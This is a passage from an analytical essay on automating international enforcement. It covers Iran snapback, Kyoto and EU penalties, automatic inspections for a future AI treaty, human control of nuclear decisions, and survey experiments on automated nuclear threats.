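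It is hard to tell how far they and other states have done so, because the monitoring system never started. Snapback restored the Council's sanctions committee for Iran and provided for a panel of independent experts to report violations. But appointing the experts requires consensus, which the Council failed to reach for a year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). By August 2026, the dispute had also kept the Council from agreeing for eight months on who should lead its committees, a record according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). China and Russia were still blocking the committee's work in September, when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog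 refers Iran to Security Council*).

On 17 September 2026, China and Russia vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate for a year, which had 11 votes in favour. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) quoted the American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, as saying that the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. This accusation comes from an interested party, and without a panel the UN has no independent body to confirm or refute it.

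Two weeks later, Britain's ambassador still described the sanctions as fully in force and "binding on every Member State" (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). The United States was pushing for a new multinational body to monitor them (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). A group of states had set up a similar team after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but its members all come from one side of the dispute.

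Resolution 2231 reversed the default for the sanctions but not for the monitoring. A more thorough design would have let the UN secretary-general's nominees take up their posts unless the Council rejected them, and kept the panel running until the Council voted to close it. Sievers and Daws mention that some sanctions committees have already used "negative consensus", under which a decision stands unless every member rejects it. This design would have given the Council better information about violations, although the Council still could not have made an unwilling government enforce the sanctions.

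### Why snapback did not restrain Iran

Iran exceeded the deal's limits for six years while snapback was available, perhaps partly because the penalty was mild. Davenport told Just Security that the returning UN sanctions would have little economic effect, because American sanctions had already ended nearly all the foreign business that the deal allowed. In the inequality, *q* was high but *S*, the loss from being punished, was small. The arms embargo mattered more, since it made Iran's supply of drones to Russia illegal, but Russia was among the states that denied the embargo existed.

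Another reason is that starting the process was a political choice. Britain, France and Germany had begun the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, then extended its time limit indefinitely because they wanted to save the agreement. A rival watching them could reasonably have put the chance of snapback well below 100%, even though nobody could have blocked it.

Iran also had little assurance that compliance would be rewarded. It was complying when the United States withdrew in 2018, and it lost the economic benefits anyway. China's ambassador argued in 2025 that the withdrawal had "left Iran with no choice" but to reduce its compliance. His account is partisan, since Iran could have remained within the limits and relied on European and Asian support, but the imbalance he identifies is real. Resolution 2231 made it difficult to block efforts to punish Iran but did not stop one government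 from withdrawing the economic benefits.

The later effects of the sanctions are even harder to judge. By September 2026 a war in Iran had lasted more than six months, and inspectors still could not verify the uranium stockpile. Nobody can separate the effects of the UN sanctions from those of the bombing, the war and the American sanctions. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a reversed default can change a violator's behaviour, though it is good evidence that one can defeat a veto.

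### The Kyoto surcharge

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that set emissions limits for industrial countries, had a fixed penalty. A country that exceeded its allowance for 2008 to 2012 would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. It would also lose the right to sell emission permits and have to submit a plan for returning to compliance. Expert teams routinely reviewed every country's figures, so no government had to accuse another. A compliance committee ruled on disputed cases but could not bargain over the 30 percent surcharge.

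If a country with an allowance of 100 emitted 110, its next allowance would shrink by 13, like borrowing 10 and repaying it after five years at about 5.4 percent annual interest. That might have been a reasonable deterrent if each country had not negotiated its own next allowance. A country that expected to lose 13 could ask for 13 more, and one that refused a new target had no future allowance to reduce.

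Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they were well above it. In December 2011 its government announced that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol and estimated that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The treaty allowed withdrawal with a year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period ended, so it never faced the surcharge. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but took no target for the next period.

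The other countries with targets stayed within their limits, some only by buying permits, and the committee never imposed the surcharge. The threat may have worked, but compliance was also easy because the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had left a large supply of cheap permits.

The committee did enforce a smaller penalty, suspension from emissions trading. It suspended Greece in 2008 because of problems with its reporting system, and restored its rights later that year once Greece had fixed the problems. It later suspended several other countries on similar grounds. A suspension took effect immediately and could end as soon as the country corrected the fault, whereas the surcharge depended on the violator agreeing to another round. A deposit like the one Reinsberg proposed for the Paris Agreement would have stopped Canada from escaping a penalty, though Canada might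 then have refused to join.

### Europe's deficit fines

European Union members have agreed to keep budget deficits below 3 percent of national output. At first, a majority of governments had to approve each step towards punishing a country that exceeded the limit. In November 2003 they declined to act against France and Germany, which had both exceeded the limit. Governments were judging one another, so those with large deficits had an obvious reason to be lenient.

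After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU reversed the voting rule for fining countries that use the euro. From 2011, a fine recommended by the European Commission, the EU's executive, for an excessive deficit took effect unless a large majority of governments rejected it within ten days. This meant that a few sympathetic governments could no longer protect a violator. The normal fine was 0.2 percent of national output.

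The new rule had its clearest test in 2016. The governments agreed that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action on their deficits, which allowed a fine of about 2 billion euros for Spain. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, citing the two countries' economic difficulties and reform efforts, and the governments accepted. In the same year Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, explained its lenient treatment of France with the words "because it is France".

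Reversing the vote had moved discretion from the governments to the Commission, which had its own political reasons to be lenient. Leniency may have been right for Spain, where unemployment was around 20 percent and a fine would have increased the deficit it was meant to punish. A fully automatic rule would have imposed the fine anyway. But governments learned to expect negotiation, and none had paid a fine for an excessive deficit by 2024, when the EU cut the fines to a maximum of 0.05 percent of output every six months.

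The EU did collect fines for false statistics. Spain had to pay about 19 million euros in 2015 and Austria nearly 27 million in 2018, both for misreporting regional accounts. Both fines went through an ordinary vote of approval. They were small and punished specific past conduct that investigators could document, so no one had to predict how an economy would respond. Whether governments pay may depend less on reversing the default than on having a penalty that officials are willing to use.

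### Inspections that start automatically

A reversed default has no effect if nobody starts the process. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This default is stronger than snapback's, but no member demanded a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and 2025.

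Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron. Their proposal, which the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published in June 2026, would let monitoring data start an inspection without any state making an accusation. It concerns a future treaty on AI and would work in three parts:

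- A global network would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and data that developers supply voluntarily.
- Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when a member asked or the data looked unusual.
- Certain anomalies in computing use would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, even if no government wanted to ask for one.

The proposal automates only the request for an inspection. Inspectors would establish what had happened, and governments could then decide on any sanction.

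Andersson Sundén and colleagues based their design on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. States inspected each other in 95 percent of the two-party cases. Agreements among many states used inspectors from an international body about 47 percent of the time, and these bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did. These figures are a guide to what states have been willing to accept, but not to which arrangements caught cheats or whether states would accept an automatic trigger.

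AI is also hard to inspect. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, but the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors could learn from an unusual rise in electricity use where to look, but not what they would find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that inspection rules would need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They leave setting the triggers to later work.

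The main advantage is that a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of a sanction. In the earlier example, frequent false alarms reduced the value of the threat to 8, too little to deter a state that would gain 10. Suppose inspectors check each report, confirm all the real violations and clear nine in ten of the false reports. The chance of a false alarm falls from 0.3 to 0.03, and the value of the threat rises to 18.8, which is more than the state would gain.

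That figure holds only if governments punish every confirmed violation. If they punish only four in ten, the threat is worth about 7.5, which is again too little to deter cheating. They would have to punish more than 53 percent. Better evidence might make governments more willing to punish violations, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect states to find a neutral body's findings harder to dismiss as political. But the IAEA's findings on Iran did not have that effect on China and Russia.

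States could combine the two methods by treating a refusal to admit inspectors as the trigger for sanctions. A state that turned inspectors away could have 30 days to let them in, for example, after which agreed sanctions would begin unless the other members voted to stop them. No government would have to make an accusation, and a refusal is much easier to establish than a secret training run. But a refusal can be ambiguous. In September 2025 Iran said that it was still assessing whether it could reach the uranium at its bombed sites, and someone would have had to decide whether that was a legitimate reason for not admitting inspectors.

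## The case for leaving every punishment to people

Opponents of delegated punishment think that most accusations against states require someone to judge an explanation, such as Iran's for keeping inspectors out. They can accept automatic sensors, automatic analysis and even inspections that begin without a vote, but they want a person to decide on each punishment. They argue that people can judge intent and context and can forgive or bargain, that someone must answer for the harm, and that a grave use of force needs an accountable decision.

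### Intent and context

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American government adopted something close to an automatic punishment. On 23 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, American aircraft would attack the anti-aircraft site responsible. Four days later, a missile destroyed a U-2 reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. The Americans correctly blamed the Soviet side, but Kennedy did not order the attack. The next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his nuclear missiles. It later emerged that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired on the plane without Moscow's permission.

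A program applying the rule of 23 October would have attacked. Better sensors would not have changed that, because Kennedy's decision depended on what Khrushchev intended and whether a deal was close. But one crisis that ended well is weak evidence. If Khrushchev had taken Kennedy's restraint for weakness, the same crisis would support the case for automated punishment.

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that automation is often brittle. Systems that follow if-then rules work well in predictable settings and poorly in new ones, and they can narrow leaders' options in a crisis. AI has since become far better at weighing context, so the argument can no longer rely on machines being rigid. A more durable objection is that nobody can test a system's judgement on enough real crises to know how it fails. Nobody can test presidents that way either, but other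 governments have long experience of how human leaders behave.

Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, said at a forum in New York in November 2026 that it is difficult for a government using military AI to interpret its rivals' intentions while also keeping track of how its own complex systems behave (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately, but feared that its speed would leave less time to deliberate and calm a crisis.

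The earlier inequality can show what good judgement is worth. Let *q*₁ be the chance that officials punish after a true report and *q*₂ the chance that they punish after a false one. Compliance is the better choice when

(*p* × *q*₁ − *f* × *q*₂) × *S* > *G*.

In the earlier example with frequent false alarms, a machine that punished every report produced a threat worth only 8, less than the violator's gain of 10. Suppose officials instead punish nine in ten true reports and two in ten false ones. The threat is then worth 15.6, and a complying state's expected loss falls from 12 to 2.4. The officials deter better than the machine although they punish less often. But if they punish seven in ten false reports rather than two, the threat is worth only 9.6, which is too little to deter the violation.

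### Forgiving and bargaining

Suppose two states always repay cooperation with cooperation and punishment with punishment. If a false alarm leads one to punish the other, they will retaliate against each other indefinitely. If each state instead leaves a share *g* of punishments unanswered, a feud lasts for 1/*g* punishments on average. For example, if each forgives one punishment in three, the average feud ends after three punishments.

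Too much forgiveness makes cheating worthwhile. In a standard version of the game, each side gets 3 points when both cooperate. A state that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0, so cheating once gains 2 points. If the partner retaliates in the next round, the cheater loses 3. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average as long as the partner retaliates at least two times in three. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who studied the evolution of cooperation, found the same limit in 1992 and called the strategy generous tit for tat.

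A program could also forgive a third of offences at random, so this arithmetic alone doesn't favour people. The case for people is that they can choose which offences to forgive and ask for something in return. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. A treaty can list conditions for lifting a penalty, but its drafters can't foresee every concession that might settle a dispute.

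Discretion also has a drawback, because governments forgive their friends more readily than their rivals. The European Commission was also using human discretion when it was lenient "because it is France."

### The law of countermeasures

International law already has rules for states that punish one another without a court. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but becomes lawful because the target broke the law first. A state might, for example, suspend a trade agreement with a country that had seized its ships. Merely unfriendly acts, such as ending aid, need no such justification. The standard statement of the rules is the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

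Article 52 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires an injured state to call on the other state to meet its obligations, notify it of any decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. The injured state can act without that notice when it urgently needs to preserve its rights. It must suspend its countermeasures if the violation has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

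A program could meet some of the conditions in the articles more easily than others:

| Condition | Could a program meet it? |
|---|---|
| The target has broken an international obligation | Only where the facts and the law are both clear |
| A call to comply comes first | Yes, with an automatic message |
| The target receives notice and an offer to negotiate | It can send both, but the offer is empty if nobody can stop the penalty |
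| The penalty is proportionate to the injury | Roughly, if the injury is a sum of money |
| The target can return to normal relations afterwards, as far as possible | Yes for a frozen account, no for destroyed equipment |
| The penalty ends when the target complies | Yes, if the program can verify compliance |
| The penalty involves no force and respects fundamental human rights | Designers can rule out force, but effects on civilians are harder to predict |

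The first condition, that the state acted wrongfully, is the hardest to establish. A sensor may show that a data centre exceeded a computing limit, but the state may interpret the limit differently or have a legal excuse, such as an event beyond its control.

Even judges find it hard to decide whether a punishment is proportionate. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States prepared to ban some Air France flights to Los Angeles in response. An arbitration tribunal later found that the American response was not clearly disproportionate, although it might have cost Air France more than the French action cost Pan Am. The tribunal considered the principle at stake as well as the money, and held that judging proportionality "can at best be accomplished by approximation". The two governments had agreed to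 arbitration on 11 July, the day before the ban was due to begin, and it never took effect. A program with no way to accept a late settlement would have imposed the ban anyway.

The exception for urgent measures leaves room for automation. A program could freeze a suspect account within seconds, before the owner moved the money, and ministers could then decide what to do next. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion need not always give notice. If other governments agree, automatic cyber retaliation would face one fewer legal obstacle, but the retaliating state would still need to know who was responsible and keep its response proportionate.

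States can also agree on special rules that replace the general ones, so a fine that all of a treaty's members have accepted, such as one taken from a deposit in a smart contract, doesn't have to follow the procedure for countermeasures. Security Council sanctions have their own legal basis in the UN Charter. The law of countermeasures is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for a state that programs a penalty on its own, without the target's consent.

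### Who answers for a mistake

A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it wrongly accuses another state, it may be responsible for a wrongful act of its own, as the International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary. It would then owe restitution or compensation. A software fault would be a poor defence, because the Commission's articles don't generally require intent. The state would also struggle to argue that the fault was beyond its control, since it chose to run the program and accepted the risk.

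The articles don't mention AI. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes interpreting them so that an AI agent's actions count as acts of the state that deployed it. It rejects legal personhood for agents as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. Rejecting personhood seems right for punishment, since an agent has no money to compensate a wrongly punished country.

Jointly run systems are more complicated. If ten states operate an automatic embargo and it hits an innocent country, that country may have a claim against each of them. But if it had agreed to the program, the others could argue that it had consented to the risk of error. A treaty would need to specify who pays for false alarms and how quickly.

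Compensation from a state does not settle which person should answer for a mistaken punishment. When a minister orders an embargo by mistake, a parliament can question or remove that minister. If a program orders it, the engineers may have followed their instructions, the operator may have had no choice, and the politicians who approved the trigger may have left office. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued similarly in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. A legislature could partly solve this problem by naming an official to answer for the system for as long as it runs, though that official might then be blamed for a decision nobody made.

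The argument for an accountable decision is strongest for military force. Countermeasures cannot include force. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, so bombing a laboratory because it broke a treaty would usually be illegal, whether a person or a program gave the order. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, which depends on facts at the time, such as whether the attack is over. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went beyond these legal rules when he told the Security Council in September 2025, "Humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

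### What states have promised

Governments have accepted some of this argument for nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. A person "in the loop" has to approve an attack, while a person "on the loop" can only veto it.

The main texts differ in how much they ask people to control:

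| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons | Joint pledge |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Understanding between two leaders |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | Policy statement in law |
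| US report to a nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding resolution |

The understanding between Biden and Xi is the narrowest on this list. It allows software to detect an attack and recommend a response, as long as a person decides whether to launch. Perimeter would arguably satisfy it if the duty crew were free to refuse. The joint pledge also covers the information leaders act on. Section 1638 states that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action, but sets no penalty for officials who ignore that policy. Even so, the section is hard to reconcile with Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, in which a president would choose the responses beforehand and a machine would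 direct one of them.

Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would stay under human control, and Pakistan has supported that principle. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea. It also found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. The review conference ended in May without an agreed declaration, according to UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026).

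In 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to declare that AI would not start decisions on nuclear use by itself. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. UN records show that Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school.

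A government could vote against the resolution and still oppose automatic launch. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, the three governments repeated their 2022 pledge and objected that the resolution gave too little weight to AI's potential benefits. They were willing to announce their own policy but would not support a UN demand for one.

The summit texts on military AI are no more binding. The 2024 summit in South Korea produced a *Blueprint for Action* that used the joint pledge's wording on nuclear weapons. Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI weapons, but the United States and China declined. On 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear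 weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their conference (WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

None of these nuclear commitments covers sanctions, cyber operations or conventional attacks, though Russia and China have made broader statements that address conventional weapons. In 2024, Russia called human control of weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but opposed the term "meaningful human control" because it has no clear legal definition. China's November 2025 arms control policy paper called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems". Neither statement sets out a procedure that another country could check.

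Efforts to write binding rules for conventional weapons have stalled. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN committee, with 5 against and 8 abstaining, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). A year later, talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to work for two more years on a possible accord. The talks require consensus, so any one country could block a deal, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

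The same UN committee approved a wider resolution on military AI in 2025, by 166 votes to 5. It called on states to address the risks and exchange views but did not require a human decision before an attack. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against the 2025 one. According to Klare, the American delegation feared it was a step towards centralised global control of AI. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force but excludes cyber capabilities. None of these texts covers sanctions, so a government could automate an embargo without breaking any of them.

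### Objections to relying on people

People also make mistakes under pressure, and automation can help them avoid some. Horowitz and colleagues argued that if automation is used well, it could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time. Supporters of leaving punishment to people can accept this. They want machines to gather and check evidence so that people have longer to think.

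The harder problem is that approval can become a formality. An official may trust the machine too much, or have only seconds to look at its recommendation. One answer is to have several people decide separately. Suppose punishment requires two officials to agree, and each approves 90 percent of true reports and 20 percent of false ones. If they judge independently, both will approve 81 percent of true reports but only 4 percent of false ones. In the earlier example, the threat is still worth about 15.7, while a complying state's expected loss falls from 2.4 to about 0.5.

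Having two officials decide on a punishment is no improvement if both read the same screen and make the same mistakes. Sharing the decision among allies helps most when each has its own inspectors or intelligence. But it also gives a violator more people to bribe or frighten, and one reluctant ally can block the punishment.

Leaving punishment to people also doesn't solve the original problem of credibility, because an alliance that is reluctant to punish will do so too rarely to deter violations, however wise its judgements are. The governments that feel most vulnerable may be the least likely to keep a promise to leave people in control. Horowitz and colleagues expected states that doubted their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept the risks of automation.

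Governments can reduce this reluctance by agreeing on the penalty before any violation. A 1994 American law required the president to impose sanctions on any additional country that tested a nuclear weapon. He had to determine that a test had taken place, but he didn't have to design a penalty or win a new vote in Congress. India tested on 11 May 1998, and President Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later. He also sanctioned Pakistan after it tested at the end of that month.

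People had therefore imposed the threatened sanctions almost at once, without a machine, but the threat had deterred neither country. Both governments wanted the bomb more than they feared the sanctions. In July, Congress exempted credit for food exports from the sanctions, partly because American farmers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan.

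## Does automation make a threat more believable?

An automatic penalty would probably not have deterred India or Pakistan in 1998 any better than the American sanctions law did. Automation can help only where a rival doubts that punishment will follow.

Those who expect automation to make a threat more believable usually argue that a machine will carry out the punishment regardless of the harm to its owner. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." They had no historical data on states using automated launch systems to coerce one another, so they tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain.

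### A Russian threat over Estonia

Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, AI systems would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version, the system is switched on.

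The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Compared with those who read that Putin would decide, those who read the automated version thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They were also less willing to support crossing it, and about 20 percent strongly opposed it, compared with 11 percent of the other group. More than 40 percent of each group still supported crossing it.

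Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated version had originally said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence, and the matching one about Putin, because a real system might well have an override. Automation again made the threat more believable. Its effect on willingness to cross the red line was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

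The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. Before that, they had read a vaguer Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), includes their average answers:

| | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, machine decides |
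|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO does not cross it | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Automation barely changed the MPs' estimate of the chance of nuclear use, but their support for crossing the line fell by about 9 percentage points, equivalent to ten or eleven MPs. On the full scale, automation increased opposition by 0.18 points. Replacing a vague warning with an open nuclear threat had increased it by 0.39, so Putin would have gained more by making the threat openly than by automating the decision.

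Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for why MPs would back down from a threat they found no more believable. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, because it is unfamiliar and nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. If the second is right, automation works by giving the target an excuse to back down. That could help enforce a treaty, since a government that wants to stop violating it may need a way to explain the retreat at home.

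These results are only a rough guide to how governments would behave. People answering a survey do not have to live with the consequences, and few MPs are experts on nuclear weapons. The MPs could also compare the two versions and may have guessed what the researchers were testing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of participants adjusting their answers for this reason. Their later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), describes the effects as "meaningful but modest."

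The threat in the experiments was also meant to protect an invasion, not to enforce a treaty. It was aimed at countries that had promised to defend the victim. If automation makes threats more believable, it does so for aggressors as well as for states enforcing an agreement.

### More fear, but not more reason to comply

In the first experiment, automation also raised by more than 13 points the perceived chance that Russia would launch by accident even if NATO respected the red line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could help the threatener by encouraging the target to back down. But the question was about an accident that would happen even if NATO respected the line, so backing down would not prevent it.

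A state's reason to comply is how much more risk it runs by crossing the line than by respecting it, as in the earlier inequality. Automation raised both risks by similar amounts, so it did not increase the difference. Among MPs, the difference was about 12 points when Putin decided and about 11 when the machine did.

Participants evidently did not make this calculation, since automation reduced their support for crossing the line. Some may have been more frightened. Others may have hoped that giving way would end the crisis and persuade Russia to switch the system off. A government with time to think might notice that an accident-prone machine endangers it whether or not it gives way, and decide to destroy the machine instead.

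### Automating the signal instead of the punishment

A state can also use automation to show that it is willing to fight, while leaving the decision to people. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models this option mathematically.

States have two standard ways to show resolve. They can pay a sunk cost, such as the price of a military exercise, which they lose whatever happens next. Or they can create an audience cost, which they suffer only if a rival challenges them and they back down. For example, a leader who publicly promises to fight would be humiliated by retreating. Political scientists call this second method tying hands.

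In the model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. A resolved defender will fight if attacked, and an unresolved one will give way. The challenger does not know which kind it faces, but it sees the defender's signal before deciding whether to attack. Some challengers want what the defender holds so much that they will attack even if certain of war.

In one of the paper's examples, with its values multiplied by ten, the prize is worth 30 to a resolved defender and 8 to an unresolved one. On average, war leaves a resolved defender with 3 and an unresolved one with −10.2, while giving way leaves either with 0. All challengers attack if they are sure the defender will give way, but only a third attack if they are sure it will fight.

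An unresolved defender that passes for a resolved one therefore keeps its prize two times in three, which is worth about 5.3, so it would spend up to that amount on a successful bluff. A resolved defender has to spend 5.3 on exercises before challengers will believe it, because an unresolved defender might also have spent any smaller amount.

Now suppose that the defender adopts a rule before it learns how much the prize will matter to it. It will hold a small exercise that costs 1 if it turns out to be resolved, and do nothing otherwise. If the rule is binding, an unresolved defender cannot hold the exercise, so even a cheap one is convincing evidence of resolve.

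The best rule changes when the defender is more likely than not to be resolved. The defender should then hold the exercise only if it is *unresolved*, so that doing nothing signals resolve. This saves money because the defender holds the exercise less often. If the chance of being resolved is 70 percent, the average cost falls from 0.7 to 0.3 times the cost of an exercise.

The table compares the methods for a defender with a 40 percent chance of being resolved.

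| Method | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 5.3, without a rule | 6.3 | 13% |
| Sunk cost of 1, under a binding rule | 8.0 | 13% |
| Audience cost of no more than 6 | 5.8 | 23% |
| Audience cost of at least 10.2 | 9.6 | 33% |

The rule adds no risk of war because it reduces what the defender must give up to send the signal without changing what the challenger learns from it. With or without the rule, war breaks out only when a resolved defender faces a challenger that nothing could deter.

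An audience cost of 10.2 or more makes backing down worse than fighting, even for an unresolved defender. This gives the defender the highest payoff, because every challenger that can be deterred stays away. But war becomes more likely, because unresolved defenders now fight challengers they would otherwise have given way to. If the audience cost can't exceed 6, unresolved defenders sometimes bluff instead. Challengers then test more threats, including some from defenders who meant them.

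A state therefore does better by committing to a signalling rule than by tying its hands when it cannot create audience costs large enough to prevent bluffing. Sawada and colleagues think this is common, citing several studies that cast doubt on whether audience costs are often that large. A state that can create such costs gets a higher payoff from tying its hands than from the rule, though this sometimes leads to more wars.

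A government could set the rule by law or build it into an algorithm. The American DEFCON system of military alert levels already links levels of threat to visible and expensive measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would notice at once if American forces reduced their alert, and complained that the alert was using up spare parts. An algorithm could go further by assessing the state's resolve and issuing warnings or using up ammunition without hurting anyone.

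Such a rule does not give a machine the authority to punish, but it could still help to enforce a treaty. For example, a law could require a government to start buying replacement supplies as soon as its cabinet decided it would support an embargo. A state thinking of cheating would see the purchases and conclude that an embargo was likely, but ministers could still call off the embargo.

An algorithm has to learn how resolved the government is, and an unresolved government has an incentive to mislead it. In the example, an unresolved defender would gain about 4.3 by holding the exercise in breach of the rule. Sawada and colleagues leave defenders who can interfere with the algorithm to future research, but their equations allow a rough estimate. If challengers think that one unresolved defender in four would break the rule, the exercise deters 34 percent of them instead of 67 percent, and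 the chance of war doubles to 26 percent.

### Is the machine really in charge?

People have to build an automated system and switch it on, and they may be able to override it or switch it off again. A leader who dreads the consequences can back out at any of these points. A real rival would find it hardest to establish that the leader has given up all of these chances, which participants in the Estonia experiments were told as a fact.

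The owner could share the source code to try to prove that nobody can stop the system. Schwartz and Horowitz think this very unlikely, because an enemy might find a weakness in the code. Even with all the code, the rival would still have to confirm that the real system was running it and that no separate switch could disconnect the system from the missiles. A successful test launch would prove only that the system can fire, since someone might still have been able to stop it.

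Schwartz and Horowitz list other things that could make a claim of automation more believable. A leader who is losing on the battlefield may seem desperate enough to take the risk, and an autocrat who distrusts his generals may prefer a machine. Spies or intercepted messages may confirm the claim. The leader can also announce the system publicly, which puts the leader's reputation at stake. But the threat then depends on this reputational risk, known as an audience cost, even though a machine was attractive because a rival would not have to trust anyone's word.

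They also point out that a rival can be deterred without being certain that the machine is real. In the earlier game of chicken, Country B stays at home if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above one in four. Suppose B thinks that human leaders would retaliate one time in ten and that a machine always would. B will then stay at home if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the machine is real.

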